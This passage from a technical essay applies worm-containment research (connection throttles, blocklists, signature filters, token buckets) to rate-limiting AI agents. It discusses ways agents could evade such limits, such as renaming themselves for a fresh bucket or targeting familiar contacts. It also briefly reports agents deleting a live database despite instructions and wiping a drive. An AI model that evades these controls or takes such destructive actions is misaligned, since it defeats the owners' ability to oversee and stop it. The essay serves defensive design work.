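Twycross and Williamson tested how the throttle affects an outbreak by releasing Nimda on an isolated network of 16 vulnerable Windows machines. They varied the share of machines with a throttle and ran each experiment ten times.

| Machines with a throttle | Spread of Nimda | Worm traffic, compared with no throttles |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 16 machines in just over 20 minutes | 100% |
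| 25% | All 16, in slightly less time | About 75% |
| 50% | All 16, in slightly less time | Less than half |
| 75% | About half the machines in 20 minutes, and not all 16 after 70 | About 10% |
| 100% | No spread | Quickly falls to zero |

Oddly, the worm spread slightly faster with a few throttles than with none. The most likely reason is chance, though lighter traffic may also have left more network capacity for the worm. Throttles on half of the machines gave defenders no extra time.

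Traffic fell much sooner than infections because a throttled machine can catch the worm but sends almost nothing afterwards. With throttles on eight machines, the other eight could still infect all 16, but only those eight generated much traffic. With throttles on 12 machines, the worm reached about eight. If a quarter of those had no throttle, two of the 16 machines, or 12.5%, were sending at full speed, which is close to the measured 10%.

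These results cast doubt on the most optimistic estimates. Balthrop and colleagues calculated that a limit of one new web server per second would slow Nimda by a factor of 400, stretching an outbreak from a day to more than a year. But they noted that a worm would spread more easily if only some machines had throttles. Throttling every second one of the 16 machines did not help at all.

### The e-mail and instant-messaging versions

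A worm that spreads by e-mail can evade the basic throttle because all its messages, however many people they reach, may go through one mail server that is already in the working set. Twycross and Williamson therefore built versions for two kinds of mail system. They also built one for UDP, which sends data without first opening a connection, and used it against the Slammer worm. The UDP version treats every outgoing packet as a connection attempt.

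For e-mail, the throttle has to track recipients instead of machines. Balthrop and colleagues compared limits of this general kind with protecting the best-connected users. Stopping a worm that spread through address books at a large university would have required protecting about 10% of users, while stopping one that followed actual e-mail traffic in a corporate department would have required protecting about 87%. Using a throttle doesn't require knowing which of these networks the next worm will use.

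*IM security*, an article by Williamson in SC Media, extends the idea to instant messaging. People chat with a small, slowly changing group of contacts, whose size hardly depends on the length of their contact list. With the article's sample settings, a user could write freely to five familiar contacts and to two others per day. This version blocks further messages instead of delaying them, presumably because a chat message that arrives the next day is of little use. An administrator can raise the limit for the few people it hinders.

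Two new contacts a day is a much better limit for AI agents than one a second. At a 63% success chance, an infected agent restricted to new contacts would take about 19 hours on average to infect another, compared with 1.6 seconds with the one-a-second limit. But Williamson assumes that a worm won't know which contacts are familiar and will mostly pick new ones. An agent that can read its own message history could identify its five familiar contacts, write to them all at once and infect about three, so R would be above 1 before the limit had any effect.

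### What counts as new for an agent

For an AI agent, the equivalent of a new machine could be a new internet address, domain, tool, recipient or repository (a project's store of code). This choice determines which behaviour counts as familiar.

Internet addresses alone reveal too little about what an agent is doing. *AgentBouncer* (2026) points out that installing a software package and sending stolen data to an attacker both look like an encrypted connection to some address on the same port. The system it describes, also called AgentBouncer, controls coding agents and therefore forces all their outside traffic through a proxy, a program that passes requests on. The proxy can see each request's full web address, type and contents. A throttle for agents could also be placed there.

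Domains are easier to work with, but five would be far too few. In *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents under strict security rules, a proxy allows 205 domains and refuses the rest. Such a list is like a working set that never changes. A domain can also be too broad. The agents that made more than 15,000 edits to the German wiki were using a single domain, so a throttle on new domains would not have delayed any edits after the first visit.

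Counting tools has the same problem. One e-mail tool can reach anybody, so an agent could spread an infection without ever using a new tool. Agents do use tools repetitively, at least in benchmarks. *TRACER* (2026) covers six test collections with 21 to 128 tools each, in which two to 17 tools made up half of the calls and 13 to 38 made up 80%.

It makes more sense to count whatever the agent could harm, such as recipients for an agent that sends messages and repositories for one that writes code. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a detection system that takes a similar approach. It learns what is normal for each user, service or program, then flags any new destination, partner service or reader of a dataset. It raises an alarm where Williamson's throttle would delay the action, but the two could use the same records.

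### Whether agents' traffic is repetitive enough

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often an AI agent contacts a destination that is new to it. *How are AI agents used?* (March 2026) noted that there was little evidence about which environments agents access. Studies since then have measured related things, and the frequency seems to depend on the agent's job.

*ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest data, a set of network recordings that they believe is the first devoted to traffic from computers that run agents. The set covers 3,114 runs, averaging 40 network flows per run for programming and data analysis and 219 for operating applications. In two kinds of research task, 57% and 59% of the traffic went to the company supplying the language model, a destination that any throttle would soon treat as familiar. But Claude Code, one of the agents tested,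 passes web searches to that company's servers, so a throttle on the user's computer would detect only the familiar connection. The published figures don't include the number of distinct destinations, though the recordings could probably be used to count them.

Li and colleagues also tested whether existing methods could recognise misuse from traffic alone. Four methods caught nearly all attacks on a website, where scanning left clear traces, but caught no cases of writing malicious code or trying to escape a sandbox. The test set had only 20 malicious runs, so the exact rates are unreliable. The pattern is still unsurprising, because a network throttle can respond only to harm that involves network connections.

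Coding agents probably return to the same places often. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 28.5 million tool calls by agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. About 77% of the calls were file operations or shell commands, and a task typically stays on one branch of one repository. A limit on new repositories would hardly affect such an agent. A limit on new addresses might affect it, because shell commands can download software from them. The logs are public and record what each call did, so someone could count the new destinations.

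Research agents look much less repetitive. Ning, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, analysed 14.44 million searches that agents sent to one search service. About 38% of the distinct queries occurred only once, and the 100 most common made up 1.5% of requests. The traffic is perfectly repetitive by machine, since it all goes to the same service, even though the topics rarely repeat. The visits that follow a search seem to be brief. According to *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* (2026), documentation websites typically receive only one or two requests per agent session.

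Websites' records suggest that agents request less popular pages than people do, but they can't show how many other places an agent visits. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) cites an experiment with a web cache, which keeps copies of popular pages. When AI traffic reached a quarter of all requests, the share of requests that the cache could not answer doubled, and with AI traffic alone it tripled.

A throttle can tolerate varied destinations if the agent is slow enough. In the data from Ning and colleagues, the median gap between an agent's searches was 13 to 17 seconds, depending on the type of task. Agents can also make several calls in one turn. In *IdeaTrail* (2026), a collection of records from agents developing scientific ideas, turns that used tools had a median of three calls and a maximum of 13. If all 13 went to new machines, Williamson's throttle would delay the last by about 12 seconds,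 and the queue would typically empty before the agent's next step. Coding agents would queue even fewer connections, since *TraceLab* (2026) found that they made only slightly more than one tool call per step.

So a limit of one new connection a second would barely slow a single agent, even if it never visited the same place twice. But an infected agent that waits for a language model between steps may be just as slow. Nimda stood out because it was at least a hundred times faster than normal use, and there may be no such gap between infected and normal agents. Tighter limits would depend on agents returning to the same places. The cap of one new contact every two hours, derived for the OpenClaw agents in the previous section, might suit a coding agent that works in one repository, but it would make a research agent useless. Even cutting the queue limit to 10 would shut down an agent that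 made 13 new connections in one batch.

Letting agents share a working set can make their traffic look more repetitive. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined a day of web fetches by an office assistant in commercial use. Sessions that fetched anything made fewer than two fetches on average, so a single session had little chance to repeat itself. But across all sessions, 24% of the distinct web addresses accounted for 64% of fetches, which implies that slightly more than half of the fetches went to a page that some session had already fetched that day. A shared list would have to hold thousands of pages to capture these repeats. It would also add a risk, because after one agent had visited a malicious page, the throttle would treat that page as familiar for all the others.

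Giving each agent its own list creates a different loophole. When the list is empty, Williamson's throttle lets the first five new connections through without delay, which is harmless on a computer that rarely restarts. Agents often start afresh, and each GitHub session in the AgentLogs data ran in a new sandbox. If each of Moonshot AI's 300 sub-agents had its own empty list, the swarm could contact 1,500 new machines before any throttle delayed a request.

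## How fast the response must be and how much of the network must be covered

How much time a throttle must provide depends on the response that follows. Cutting off infected machines one by one has to happen much sooner than blocking the worm itself, and neither works well if too many paths between machines stay open. Moore and colleagues simulated the Code Red worm to estimate how fast each response must be and how many of those paths it must cover.

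### Blocking machines or blocking the worm

The simulation used the Code Red figures given earlier, 360,000 vulnerable machines and 10 attempts a second. Moore and colleagues called a response completely effective if, in 95% of runs, the worm reached no more than 1% of the vulnerable machines in 24 hours. The reaction time included detecting an infection, notifying all the other machines and activating the block. At first, the researchers assumed an ideal network in which every healthy machine took part in the blocking and was notified at the same moment.

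One study compared two ways to contain a worm. With a blocklist, machines ignore all traffic from the addresses of known infected machines. With a content filter, they drop any message containing the worm's signature, a piece of data that appears in every copy. The blocklist had to act within 20 minutes, but the filter could take two hours.

A blocklist needs a separate entry for each infected machine, and each machine can spread the worm until its entry takes effect. A filter that uses a signature taken from the first copy of the worm stops all the other copies, including those on machines that nobody has identified as infected. The filter can therefore start later and still contain the worm, provided the worm hasn't spread too far. In two hours, one infected machine leads to about 400 on average, or 0.1% of the vulnerable machines.

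The blocklist's deadline is the 1/(vp) from the earlier section on spread. The filter's deadline is the time the worm takes to grow from one machine to M machines, the most that defenders are willing to lose:

filter deadline ≈ ln M / (vp)

If M is 3,600, or 1% of the vulnerable machines, ln M is about 8, so the filter can take about eight times as long as the blocklist. In the simulations, it could take only six times as long, at least partly because they allowed for lucky outbreaks.

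Infections rose steeply when the blocklist's reaction time went from 20 to 30 minutes. Even at 30 minutes, the worm never reaches some vulnerable machines, because each infected machine is blocked after 18,000 attempts. Moore and colleagues are therefore not quite right that any delay above 20 minutes eventually lets the worm infect every vulnerable machine. In an outbreak of this kind, the share z of vulnerable machines that the worm eventually infects solves z = 1 − e^(−Rz). This gives 59% for a reaction time of 30 minutes, 94% for an hour and more than 99% for two hours.

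Faster worms leave much less time. At 100 attempts a second, holding the worm to 10% of the vulnerable machines required a blocklist within three minutes or a filter within 18. (The paper elsewhere gives 18 minutes as the deadline for 1%, but 10% fits the growth equation better.) Three minutes is probably too long for the blocklist, because R reaches 1 after two minutes at that speed. At 1,000 attempts a second, even a filter had to start within two minutes. Throttling the worm tenfold lengthens both the filter's and the blocklist's deadlines about tenfold.

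### Accounts, prompts and packages

For AI agents, a blocklist might contain accounts, access keys or individual agents. A signature might be the text of a planted prompt, a malicious file or the traces of an attack on a flaw the agents share.

AI companies already have trouble with blocklists. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes services that resell access to its Claude models through networks of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic bans one account, another replaces it, and a single network ran more than 20,000 at once. According to The Hacker News (2026), the buyers wanted Claude's answers to train their own models. Banning these accounts one at a time is similar to blocklisting infected machines, although the accounts weren't infecting each other.

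The ChainDrop worm shows how many blocklist entries a signature could replace. It spread in August 2026 through npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages (ready-made code that other programs download). It hit more than 400 packages with two billion monthly installs between them (Muncaster, 2026, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*). On a developer's computer, the worm looked for the credentials needed to publish packages and used them to release infected versions of that developer's own work. It also wrote itself into the settings of coding agents such as Claude Code. A Russian news report, *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), counts 2,212 malicious releases. A blocklist would need an entry for each one, while a signature filter could look for the worm's loader, which sat in files with recognisable names.

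But a signature helps only where someone applies it. In September, the security company Aikido found the payload of an older npm worm, Shai-Hulud, in four new package releases. npm's malware scanning missed the payload even though researchers had already documented it, according to *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026).

A worm can also change its content. Moore and colleagues note that if every infected machine sent a different version, a filter would need one signature per machine and would work no better than a blocklist. Language models make this easier because they can reword a prompt or write a new attack for each target, as Guan and colleagues' laboratory worm does. A filter against such a worm would have to recognise something its copies still share, if they share anything.

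Agents are also harder to repair. Patching the flaw that Code Red exploited made a machine immune, but Wang and Saxena point out that no complete fix exists for planted instructions, since attackers adapt to published defences. When trading agents cause a crash by all reacting to the same headline, there may be nothing to patch, because each agent reacts correctly to what it has read.

Where a signature exists, it could make a limit on agents much more practical. If the 40,000 OpenClaw agents in the projection by Zhang and colleagues were each limited to one new contact an hour, and each contact had a 63% chance of passing on the infection, a blocklist would have to remove each infected agent within 1.6 hours. A filter that must act before the infection reaches 1% of the agents would have about nine and a half hours on average, enough time for a security team to find the planted text during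 a normal working day.

### A few open paths can be enough

Because no real network has every machine taking part in containment, Moore and colleagues rebuilt their simulation on a map of the internet from the day Code Red appeared. The map had 11,582 separately run networks, 6,378 of which contained vulnerable machines. For each pair of vulnerable machines, they worked out which networks the traffic between them would cross. They defined a deployment's coverage as the share of these paths on which at least one network filtered out the worm.

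They compared filtering by randomly chosen customer networks, such as those of companies and universities, with filtering by the best-connected internet providers. Customer networks could check only their own traffic, while providers could also check traffic passing through on its way elsewhere. These are the results for Code Red at its normal speed with a filter that starts after two hours:

| Who filters | Paths between machines covered | Vulnerable machines infected after 24 hours |
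|---|---|---|
| 75% of customer networks | 74.6% | More than 25% |
| 20 best-connected providers | 95.0% | Less than half |
| 40 best-connected providers | 98.2% | Less than 5% |

The top ten providers alone covered 88.3% of paths. Getting 40 companies to cooperate is difficult, but surely easier than persuading the operators of thousands of customer networks.

Even the 100 best-connected providers could not contain a faster worm. At 100 attempts a second, it reached at least 18% of the vulnerable machines however quickly the filtering started. At 60 it still reached 10%, and the providers could hold a worm to 1% only if it made no more than about 30 attempts a second. When half of the customer networks filtered instead, the limit for 1% was two attempts a second, even though more than 5,000 networks took part. Above these limits, reacting faster doesn't help because the worm spreads along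 paths that the filters don't cover.

The paper attributes this to the 0.3% of paths that the 100 providers left open. But that figure counts paths between networks, and 1.1% of the paths between individual machines were open. Most of these were probably between machines inside the same network, since filtering by every network on the map would still have left 0.7% open.

The location of the open paths seems to matter as much as their number. If they were spread evenly, a worm making 100 attempts a second would grow along them about as fast as a worm making one attempt a second on an open network. From one infected machine, it would typically infect a few thousand in a day, around 1% of those vulnerable. The simulated worm reached 18%, presumably because it got inside a few large networks and spread through them. A company whose agents can freely message each other may have the same problem,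 even if it strictly limits everything that enters or leaves.

### Rate limits with partial coverage

These coverage results are for filters, which block the worm completely. A rate limit lets some of it through, so its benefit depends on coverage in a different way. Suppose a share q of machines have a throttle that cuts their speed to a fraction α, and the rest have none. The average speed is then 1 − q + αq of the original, so

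doubling time = ln 2 / (vp(1 − q + αq))

For Code Red with a tenfold throttle, this gives:

| Machines with a throttle | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 14 minutes |
| 50% | 25 minutes |
| 75% | 42 minutes |
| 90% | 73 minutes |
| 99% | 2.1 hours |
| 100% | 2.3 hours |

The worm's growth rate falls linearly as coverage rises, but its doubling time increases mostly at high coverage. Raising coverage from zero to 50% adds 11 minutes to the doubling time, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds almost an hour. This helps explain why throttles on half of the 16 machines in the Nimda experiment had so little effect.

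A limit at a central point that counts each machine separately has the same effect as a throttle on every machine whose traffic crosses it. Wong and colleagues (2004) compared limits on individual machines, at the routers that connect local networks and at the backbone routers that carry traffic between them. According to Jamil and Chen's summary in *Effectiveness of Rate Control in Slowing Down Worm Epidemics*, limits on machines or local routers slowed a worm only in proportion to their number, and backbone limits worked best. By the formula above, a tenfold limit at the ten best-connected providers in the Code Red map would lengthen the doubling time to a little over an hour. Achieving the same with throttles on individual machines would require about 318,000 of them.

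Jamil and Chen object that the analysis assumed a star-shaped network, in which all traffic between the outer machines passes through one hub, and that the internet doesn't look like this. This is a good reason to distrust the exact size of the advantage, but central points also had a wide advantage on the map used by Moore and colleagues, which came from real routing data. AI agents may fit the star better than the internet of 2001 did, because so many of them depend on a few companies' models.

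Jamil and Chen used a model of how disease spreads in households, where people infect their own families faster than strangers. In their version, each household is a group of machines behind one router. They simulated a worm like Slammer among 120,000 machines in ten equal households, and varied how many routers had a throttle.

Throttling only outgoing traffic slowed the outbreak, but infected machines behind unthrottled routers could still attack every household at full speed. Throttling both directions worked much better. If almost nothing gets in or out of a household, an outbreak inside it has only a tenth of the machines to infect, so it grows a tenth as fast. If the same machines were split into a hundred households, it would grow a hundredth as fast. Unlike Williamson's throttle, an incoming limit also protects the network that installs it.

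Incoming worm traffic arrives from many sources at once and is harder to recognise than one machine's outgoing burst. Jamil and Chen assumed that the incoming throttle would not start until a quarter of all machines had the worm. From then on, the worm takes ten times as long to spread from a quarter to three quarters of the machines in a protected household as it would without throttles. For agents, this suggests limiting how many outside messages a team's agents read as well as how many they send. The limit on reading could be in place from the start, which would avoid the delay but interfere somewhat with ordinary work.

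Combining defences can reduce the coverage each one needs. Chen, Gao and Ji studied four defences, including Williamson's throttle, in *On Effectiveness of Defense Systems against Active Worms*, and found that each needed a great many installations to work alone. They considered a combination more promising. In their model of a worm like Code Red, halving the number of vulnerable machines delayed the peak of the outbreak from 24.8 to 54.3 hours. The time to the peak more than doubled because owners were also continually cleaning and patching a few machines, and they could keep up better with a slower worm.

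### Where a limit on agents could go

Four kinds of places carry enough agent activity to be comparable to the big internet providers of 2001. They differ in what a rate limit could count and how easily an agent can avoid it.

| Place | What a limit could count | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers | Requests to the model | Extra accounts, other providers, a model on the user's own hardware |
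| Cloud platforms | Connections from rented machines | Other hosting companies, home and office computers |
| Tool gateways | Tool calls and their recipients | Direct connections, shell commands |
| Code hosts and package registries | Changes and releases | Other hosts, private copies |

Activity seems most concentrated at the model providers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agent products, found that almost all use models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) call the few companies that run such models a "chokepoint" and consider it the most reliable place to detect agents that have escaped human control. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) notes that malicious operators also tend to use hosted models, because these are the most capable and the easiest to get. The provider logs each request against an account,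 even when the model is open and the customer could have run it at home.

A provider's limit would be fairly crude, though. It counts how often an agent requests a next step from the model, and a single step can start a script that opens thousands of connections. Limits per account also fail against networks like those Anthropic found, which spread their requests over many accounts and several cloud platforms. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), most agents let the user switch between providers, resellers and a local model by changing one setting. Providers would therefore have to coordinate their limits, much as Moore and colleagues thought internet providers would.

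Cloud platforms could cover some of the agents that avoid the model companies. Ollama is a popular program for hosting models on one's own hardware. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year for computers running Ollama that answered requests from anyone. They found 152,137 addresses, and ten hosting companies accounted for 46.7% of the observations. That share is useful but far below the 88% of paths that ten internet providers covered in 2001. A blocklist would also soon be out of date, because about 775 new addresses appeared each day and 26.4% of all addresses showed up on only one day.

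Owners rarely fixed their servers either. For five known security flaws, at most 2.9% of the affected addresses were upgraded to a safe version. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend safer default settings and warnings from hosting companies, rather than relying on each owner. Their scan could not detect servers behind firewalls or on unusual ports, where someone with bad intentions would probably put one.

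There is less evidence about tool gateways, the programs that pass an agent's requests on to its tools. They are attractive because they can count an agent's actions, such as sending a message to a new recipient. But *How are AI agents used?*, which examined 177,000 published tools, notes that public collections are only one way developers distribute tools. Nobody seems to know what share of tool calls passes through any common point.

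Rate limits are easier to put in place inside one company. *Bending the Curve* (2026), a study of ransomware, notes that a few central systems, including those that handle logins, software installation and backups, can largely determine the outcome of an attack. A company controls these systems, so it could limit how fast agents use them without waiting for anyone else to act.

EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that 110 million GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to code) in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, or about 42 a second on one site. The agents' share of all pull requests rose from 17% in March to more than 40% in September, so a limit set in the spring would have needed changing by autumn.

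A limit on publishing isn't enough when one release reaches a large audience. The first package ChainDrop compromised was keyv, which other programs download 154 million times a week, or about 255 times a second. Limiting every developer to one release a day would not have protected keyv's users from the first bad release. The registry would also have to slow distribution, for example by holding back each new version for a few hours while scanners examine it. Urgent security fixes would then need a quicker route, which a worm might also use.

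Openly available models leave a different kind of gap in coverage because people can run them on their own machines. *Detecting Shadow AI* notes that a model run this way produces no external model traffic, and Bollinger and colleagues expect outsiders to see less as agents move to local hardware. Suppose model providers' limits slowed 95% of agents tenfold and the other 5% ran on private machines without limits. By the formula above, an outbreak that struck agents at random would still spread about seven times more slowly than it would with no limits.

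Someone who releases a worm can choose a model that the providers' rate limits don't cover. Those limits would not cover any copy of a worm like the one Guan and colleagues built in the laboratory. High coverage at the providers still helps against accidents, because ordinary users mostly run mainstream products.

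## Limits on what agents do

A limit on new connections does little to stop an agent from doing harm through a connection it is supposed to have, such as the one to its owner's mail server. Containing that harm requires a limit on how many actions the agent takes.

### The token bucket

The usual way to cap a rate is the token bucket. Picture a bucket that starts full with B tokens. Each action removes one, and r new tokens arrive every second until the bucket is full again. When it is empty, the software refuses further actions or, if it is a throttle, makes them wait. (These tokens are only a way of counting. They are unrelated to the access tokens that identify an agent, and to the tokens of text by which AI companies measure use of a model.)

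In any period of t seconds,

actions allowed ≤ B + rt

because the bucket holds at most B tokens when the period begins, at most rt arrive during it, and each action uses one up. A bucket of ten tokens that refills at ten a minute allows 20 actions in the first minute and 610 in the first hour. The size of the bucket matters most over short periods and the refill rate over long ones.

The formula also gives the maximum number of actions an agent can take before anyone stops it, which is B + rD for a reaction time of D. If the owner needs 15 minutes, the bucket above allows 160 actions. An owner who could tolerate only 50 might choose a bucket of five that refills at three a minute.

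A sliding window is a slightly different rule, which allows at most N actions in any period of length W. *Planning Ahead Under Rate Limits* (2026) proves that a bucket that holds L tokens and gains L every 60 seconds never refuses an agent that asks for at most L tokens in any 60-second window. If the bucket did refuse the agent u seconds after it was last full, the agent would have to have asked for more than L(1 + u/60) tokens since then. But it takes at most 1 + u/60 windows to cover those u seconds, and the agent asks for at most L tokens in each, so this is impossible.

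A token bucket that holds L actions and refills at L a minute can let through 2L actions in one minute, L at once and L more as it refills. To enforce a strict limit of 60 a minute, an operator has to make the bucket smaller or refill it more slowly, so that its capacity plus a minute's refill comes to 60.

Other limits cap something other than a rate:

| Limit | Most actions in time t | Weakness |
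|---|---|---|
| Token bucket | B + rt | Allows a burst of B after any quiet spell |
| Sliding window, N per period W | N for each window needed to cover t | Allows all N at once |
| At most C agents running at once | C(t/s + 1), if an action takes at least s | Faster agents do more |
| At most m sub-agents per agent | No maximum | Doesn't restrict the agents' other actions |
| Budget of T actions | T | Allows all T at once |

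A cap on the number of simultaneous agents allows more actions per minute as models get faster. Ten agents that each act every 15 seconds take 40 actions a minute, but if a new model lets them act every three seconds, they take 200. A cap on the number of sub-agents each agent may start, m, limits growth. It corresponds to R in the worm models, the average number of machines that each infected machine infects. If m is three, a single agent can lead to 59,049 agents in the tenth generation alone.

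Of these limits, only a budget holds however long the agent runs, which makes it useful against slow activity. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) suggests very tight budgets of 10, 15 or 30 tool calls per session, depending on how strict the operator wants to be. It also has a spending cut-off, but this acts only after a call has taken the total past the threshold. Checking the likely cost before each call avoids this overshoot. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents of agents overrunning their budgets and reports a test in which two systems that check first each refused 30 out of 30 calls in advance, with no overshoot.

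### One bucket for the whole swarm

If n agents each have their own bucket, together they can take

n(B + rt)

actions. Give each of Moonshot AI's 300 sub-agents the bucket of ten tokens that refills at ten a minute, and the swarm can take 3,000 actions immediately and 6,000 within the first minute, while every agent keeps to its limit. An agent that can start others can also get round its own empty bucket, because each new agent arrives with a full one.

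With a single shared bucket of the same size, the swarm gets 20 actions in the first minute, however many agents it has. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends one bucket for all the agents that use the same API key, the password a program uses to call a company's service. This helps, but one customer can have many keys or, like the resellers that Anthropic found, many accounts. The bucket should belong to the person or organisation responsible for the agents, and somebody has to establish who that is.

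Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, limits deletions both for each program and for all the programs on a subscription together. According to Microsoft's *Understand how Azure Resource Manager throttles requests*, each program that signs in starts with an allowance of 200 deletions, which refills at ten a second, so it can make 800 in a minute. The subscription's limit is 15 times that of one program, so a hundred programs can make 12,000 deletions in a minute rather than 80,000. The limits apply separately in each Azure region, so an agent that works in several regions gets several allowances.

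One runaway agent can empty a shared bucket for all the others, including any agent trying to repair the damage. An operator can avoid this by also giving each agent its own small bucket, or by dividing the shared allowance into fixed quotas.

*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) compared several ways of enforcing a shared budget, with five runs of each. In each run, three agents had to finish a task using no more than 20 commands between them.

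| How the team learned of or met the limit | Runs that went over 20 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 |
| Team that could see the running total | 4 of 5 |
| Software that refused the 21st command | 0 of 5 |
| Fixed quotas, 14 for one agent and 6 for another | 0 of 5 |

Ordinary teams ran 57 to 72 commands. Refusing the extra commands didn't reduce the teams' average progress on the task. The teams with quotas made the most progress, but the refusal runs had an additional sign-off check, so that comparison isn't fair. The experiment was small, with five runs on one model, but the difference between showing agents a limit and enforcing it is hard to attribute to chance. Quotas suit a team whose members are known in advance. A swarm that creates sub-agents as it works would have to keep redividing its quotas.

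Giving each agent its own bucket becomes less useful every year as computing hardware grows. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, written for the research group Epoch AI in November 2026, estimated that the capacity of AI chips to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. If all of that growth went into running more agents, the total number of actions the buckets allow would, at that rate, double about every five and a half months without anyone loosening a limit. Some of the growth will presumably go into making agents faster instead, which a bucket does restrain.

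Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that the chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents at once on a fairly cheap model. If each agent took ten actions a minute, the total would be 19 billion actions a minute. Li and Bye are unsure whether there will be enough demand to keep so many agents busy.

A shared limit can soon become too tight for honest users. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled roughly every month. If their agents' actions grew at the same pace, they would reach a limit set at ten times current use in little more than three months.

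### Weighing actions by how hard they are to undo

Ten edited files and ten deleted databases use the same ten tokens, although the owner can probably restore the files in minutes. It makes more sense to be generous with actions that are easy to undo and strict with the rest. Suppose the person responsible for an agent needs 15 minutes to notice a problem and stop it:

| Kind of action | Limit | Most that can take effect in 15 minutes |
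|---|---|---|
| Reading | None | Any number |
| Changes the owner can undo | Ten at once, then ten a minute | 160 |
| Permanent deletions | One an hour, each after a 30-minute delay | None |

The owner then has up to 160 changes to reverse, which is tedious but possible. The delay is the important part of the limit on deletions, because a single deletion can do serious damage, as it did at PocketOS. In another case, in July 2025, an agent deleted a live database during a code freeze. *Bounded Loops* (2026) notes that the agent had acknowledged the instruction not to touch the database, but no software enforced it. If such a deletion has to wait 30 minutes, the owner can cancel it. The delay should be longer than the owner's reaction time, and the hourly cap keeps the list of waiting deletions short enough to read. A trash folder has much the same effect, because it lets the owner undo a deletion.

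Separate buckets for each kind of action work better than the simpler design of one bucket in which a deletion uses more tokens than an edit. If the single bucket refills at ten tokens a minute and an edit uses one token, a deletion must use 600 to keep the long-run rate to one an hour. The bucket must then hold at least 600 tokens, or the agent could never delete anything, but a full bucket would also allow 600 edits at once. Microsoft combines the two ideas in a limit on its identity service, where some requests use more of the limit than others and writes have a separate quota.

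Azure also keeps separate buckets for reads, writes and deletions, but the deletion bucket is the same size as the write bucket, and a program can send 200 deletions in the first second. Azure's older limits allowed 15,000 deletions an hour but only 1,200 writes. These limits presumably exist to protect Microsoft's servers from overload, and a deletion may be little work for a server even when it does the customer serious harm. An agent may therefore be able to do lasting damage without exceeding a service's existing limits.

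Deciding which actions the owner can undo is difficult. Nobody can unsend an email, so messages to outsiders need a strict limit of their own. A developer can withdraw a bad software release, but not from the computers that have already downloaded it. An edit can also make later damage permanent, for example by turning off backups. Letting an agent read without limit carries some risk too, because it may come across planted instructions or collect secrets to send out later.

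Limits on actions such as sending or deleting are hard to apply to shell commands, because a command can do any of these things and it is difficult to tell which from its text. *Bounded Loops* mentions an agent that set out to clear a project's cache and removed an entire drive. A mail server or database is a better place for these limits because it receives an explicit request to send or delete something.

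### Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is a set of software packages for controlling agents. Microsoft's *Tutorial 14 — Kill Switch & Rate Limiting* describes token buckets whose size depends on how much the operator trusts the agent. The toolkit calls the levels of trust "rings".

| Ring | Meant for | Bucket size | Refill per second | Most actions in the first minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
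| 0 | Infrastructure | 200 | 100 | 6,200 |
| 1 | Highly trusted agents | 100 | 50 | 3,100 |
| 2 | Most agents | 40 | 20 | 1,240 |
| 3 | New or untrusted agents | 10 | 5 | 310 |

These default limits are loose. Even the strictest ring would hardly ever slow the search agents studied by Ning and colleagues, which typically left more than ten seconds between searches, but it would stop a script stuck in a loop. The defaults also loosen as agents gain privileges, although a privileged agent can do more harm with each action. An operator can correct for this by making dangerous requests use more than the default one token each.

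A second part of the toolkit provides the shared bucket needed to limit a swarm. By default, each agent has a bucket of 20 tokens that refills at 10 per second, and all the agents share a bucket of 200 that refills at 100 per second. Ten agents working at full speed use the whole shared allowance, so adding more agents doesn't increase the total rate. When an agent has used 80% of its own allowance, the software warns it to slow down before refusing anything.

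The per-agent buckets are easier to get around. The software identifies an agent by a name in its request header, so an agent that can write its own headers could take a new name and get a full bucket, unless some other component checks the name. A shared bucket would still limit an agent that did this, which is another reason to have one. An agent also gets a full bucket when it is promoted to a more trusted ring.

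The toolkit also has a kill switch that terminates an agent and rolls back any unfinished steps. Repeatedly exceeding a rate limit is one of the listed grounds for using it. Williamson's throttle similarly combines a limit with a cut-off.

### GitHub's workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents in response to events on the site, such as a user reporting a bug. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes controls that come closer to basing limits on the consequences of actions. The agent can only read. To post a comment or change something, it sends a request to separate software, which checks the request, applies limits and carries it out.

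The strictest defaults apply to actions that start more agents. A run can assign one task to another agent and start one other workflow. According to GitHub's documentation, three assignments per run would cause exponential growth, while one creates only a chain. In terms of the worm models, R is at most 1. The chain can still continue indefinitely, so GitHub adds time limits. An agent's run ends after 20 minutes by default, and an operator can set a date after which the workflow no longer starts.

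An operator can raise the maximum, but can't switch off the ten-second delay between assignments or the five-second delay between starting workflows. These delays spread the load on GitHub's servers, and are much too short for a person to read what an agent is about to do. To allow time for review, an operator can require approval, which holds an action until a named reviewer allows it. When nobody is watching, an approval rule is safer than a delay because the action doesn't go ahead, but legitimate work also stops until the reviewer comes back.

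GitHub also allows only one agent job at a time for each AI engine, and operators can limit how often a user starts workflows, for instance to five runs an hour. By default, the per-user limit exempts everyone with permission to change the project. It therefore protects against strangers, but not against a maintainer's mistake or a thief using a maintainer's account unless an operator removes the exemption.

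### Bounded Autonomy

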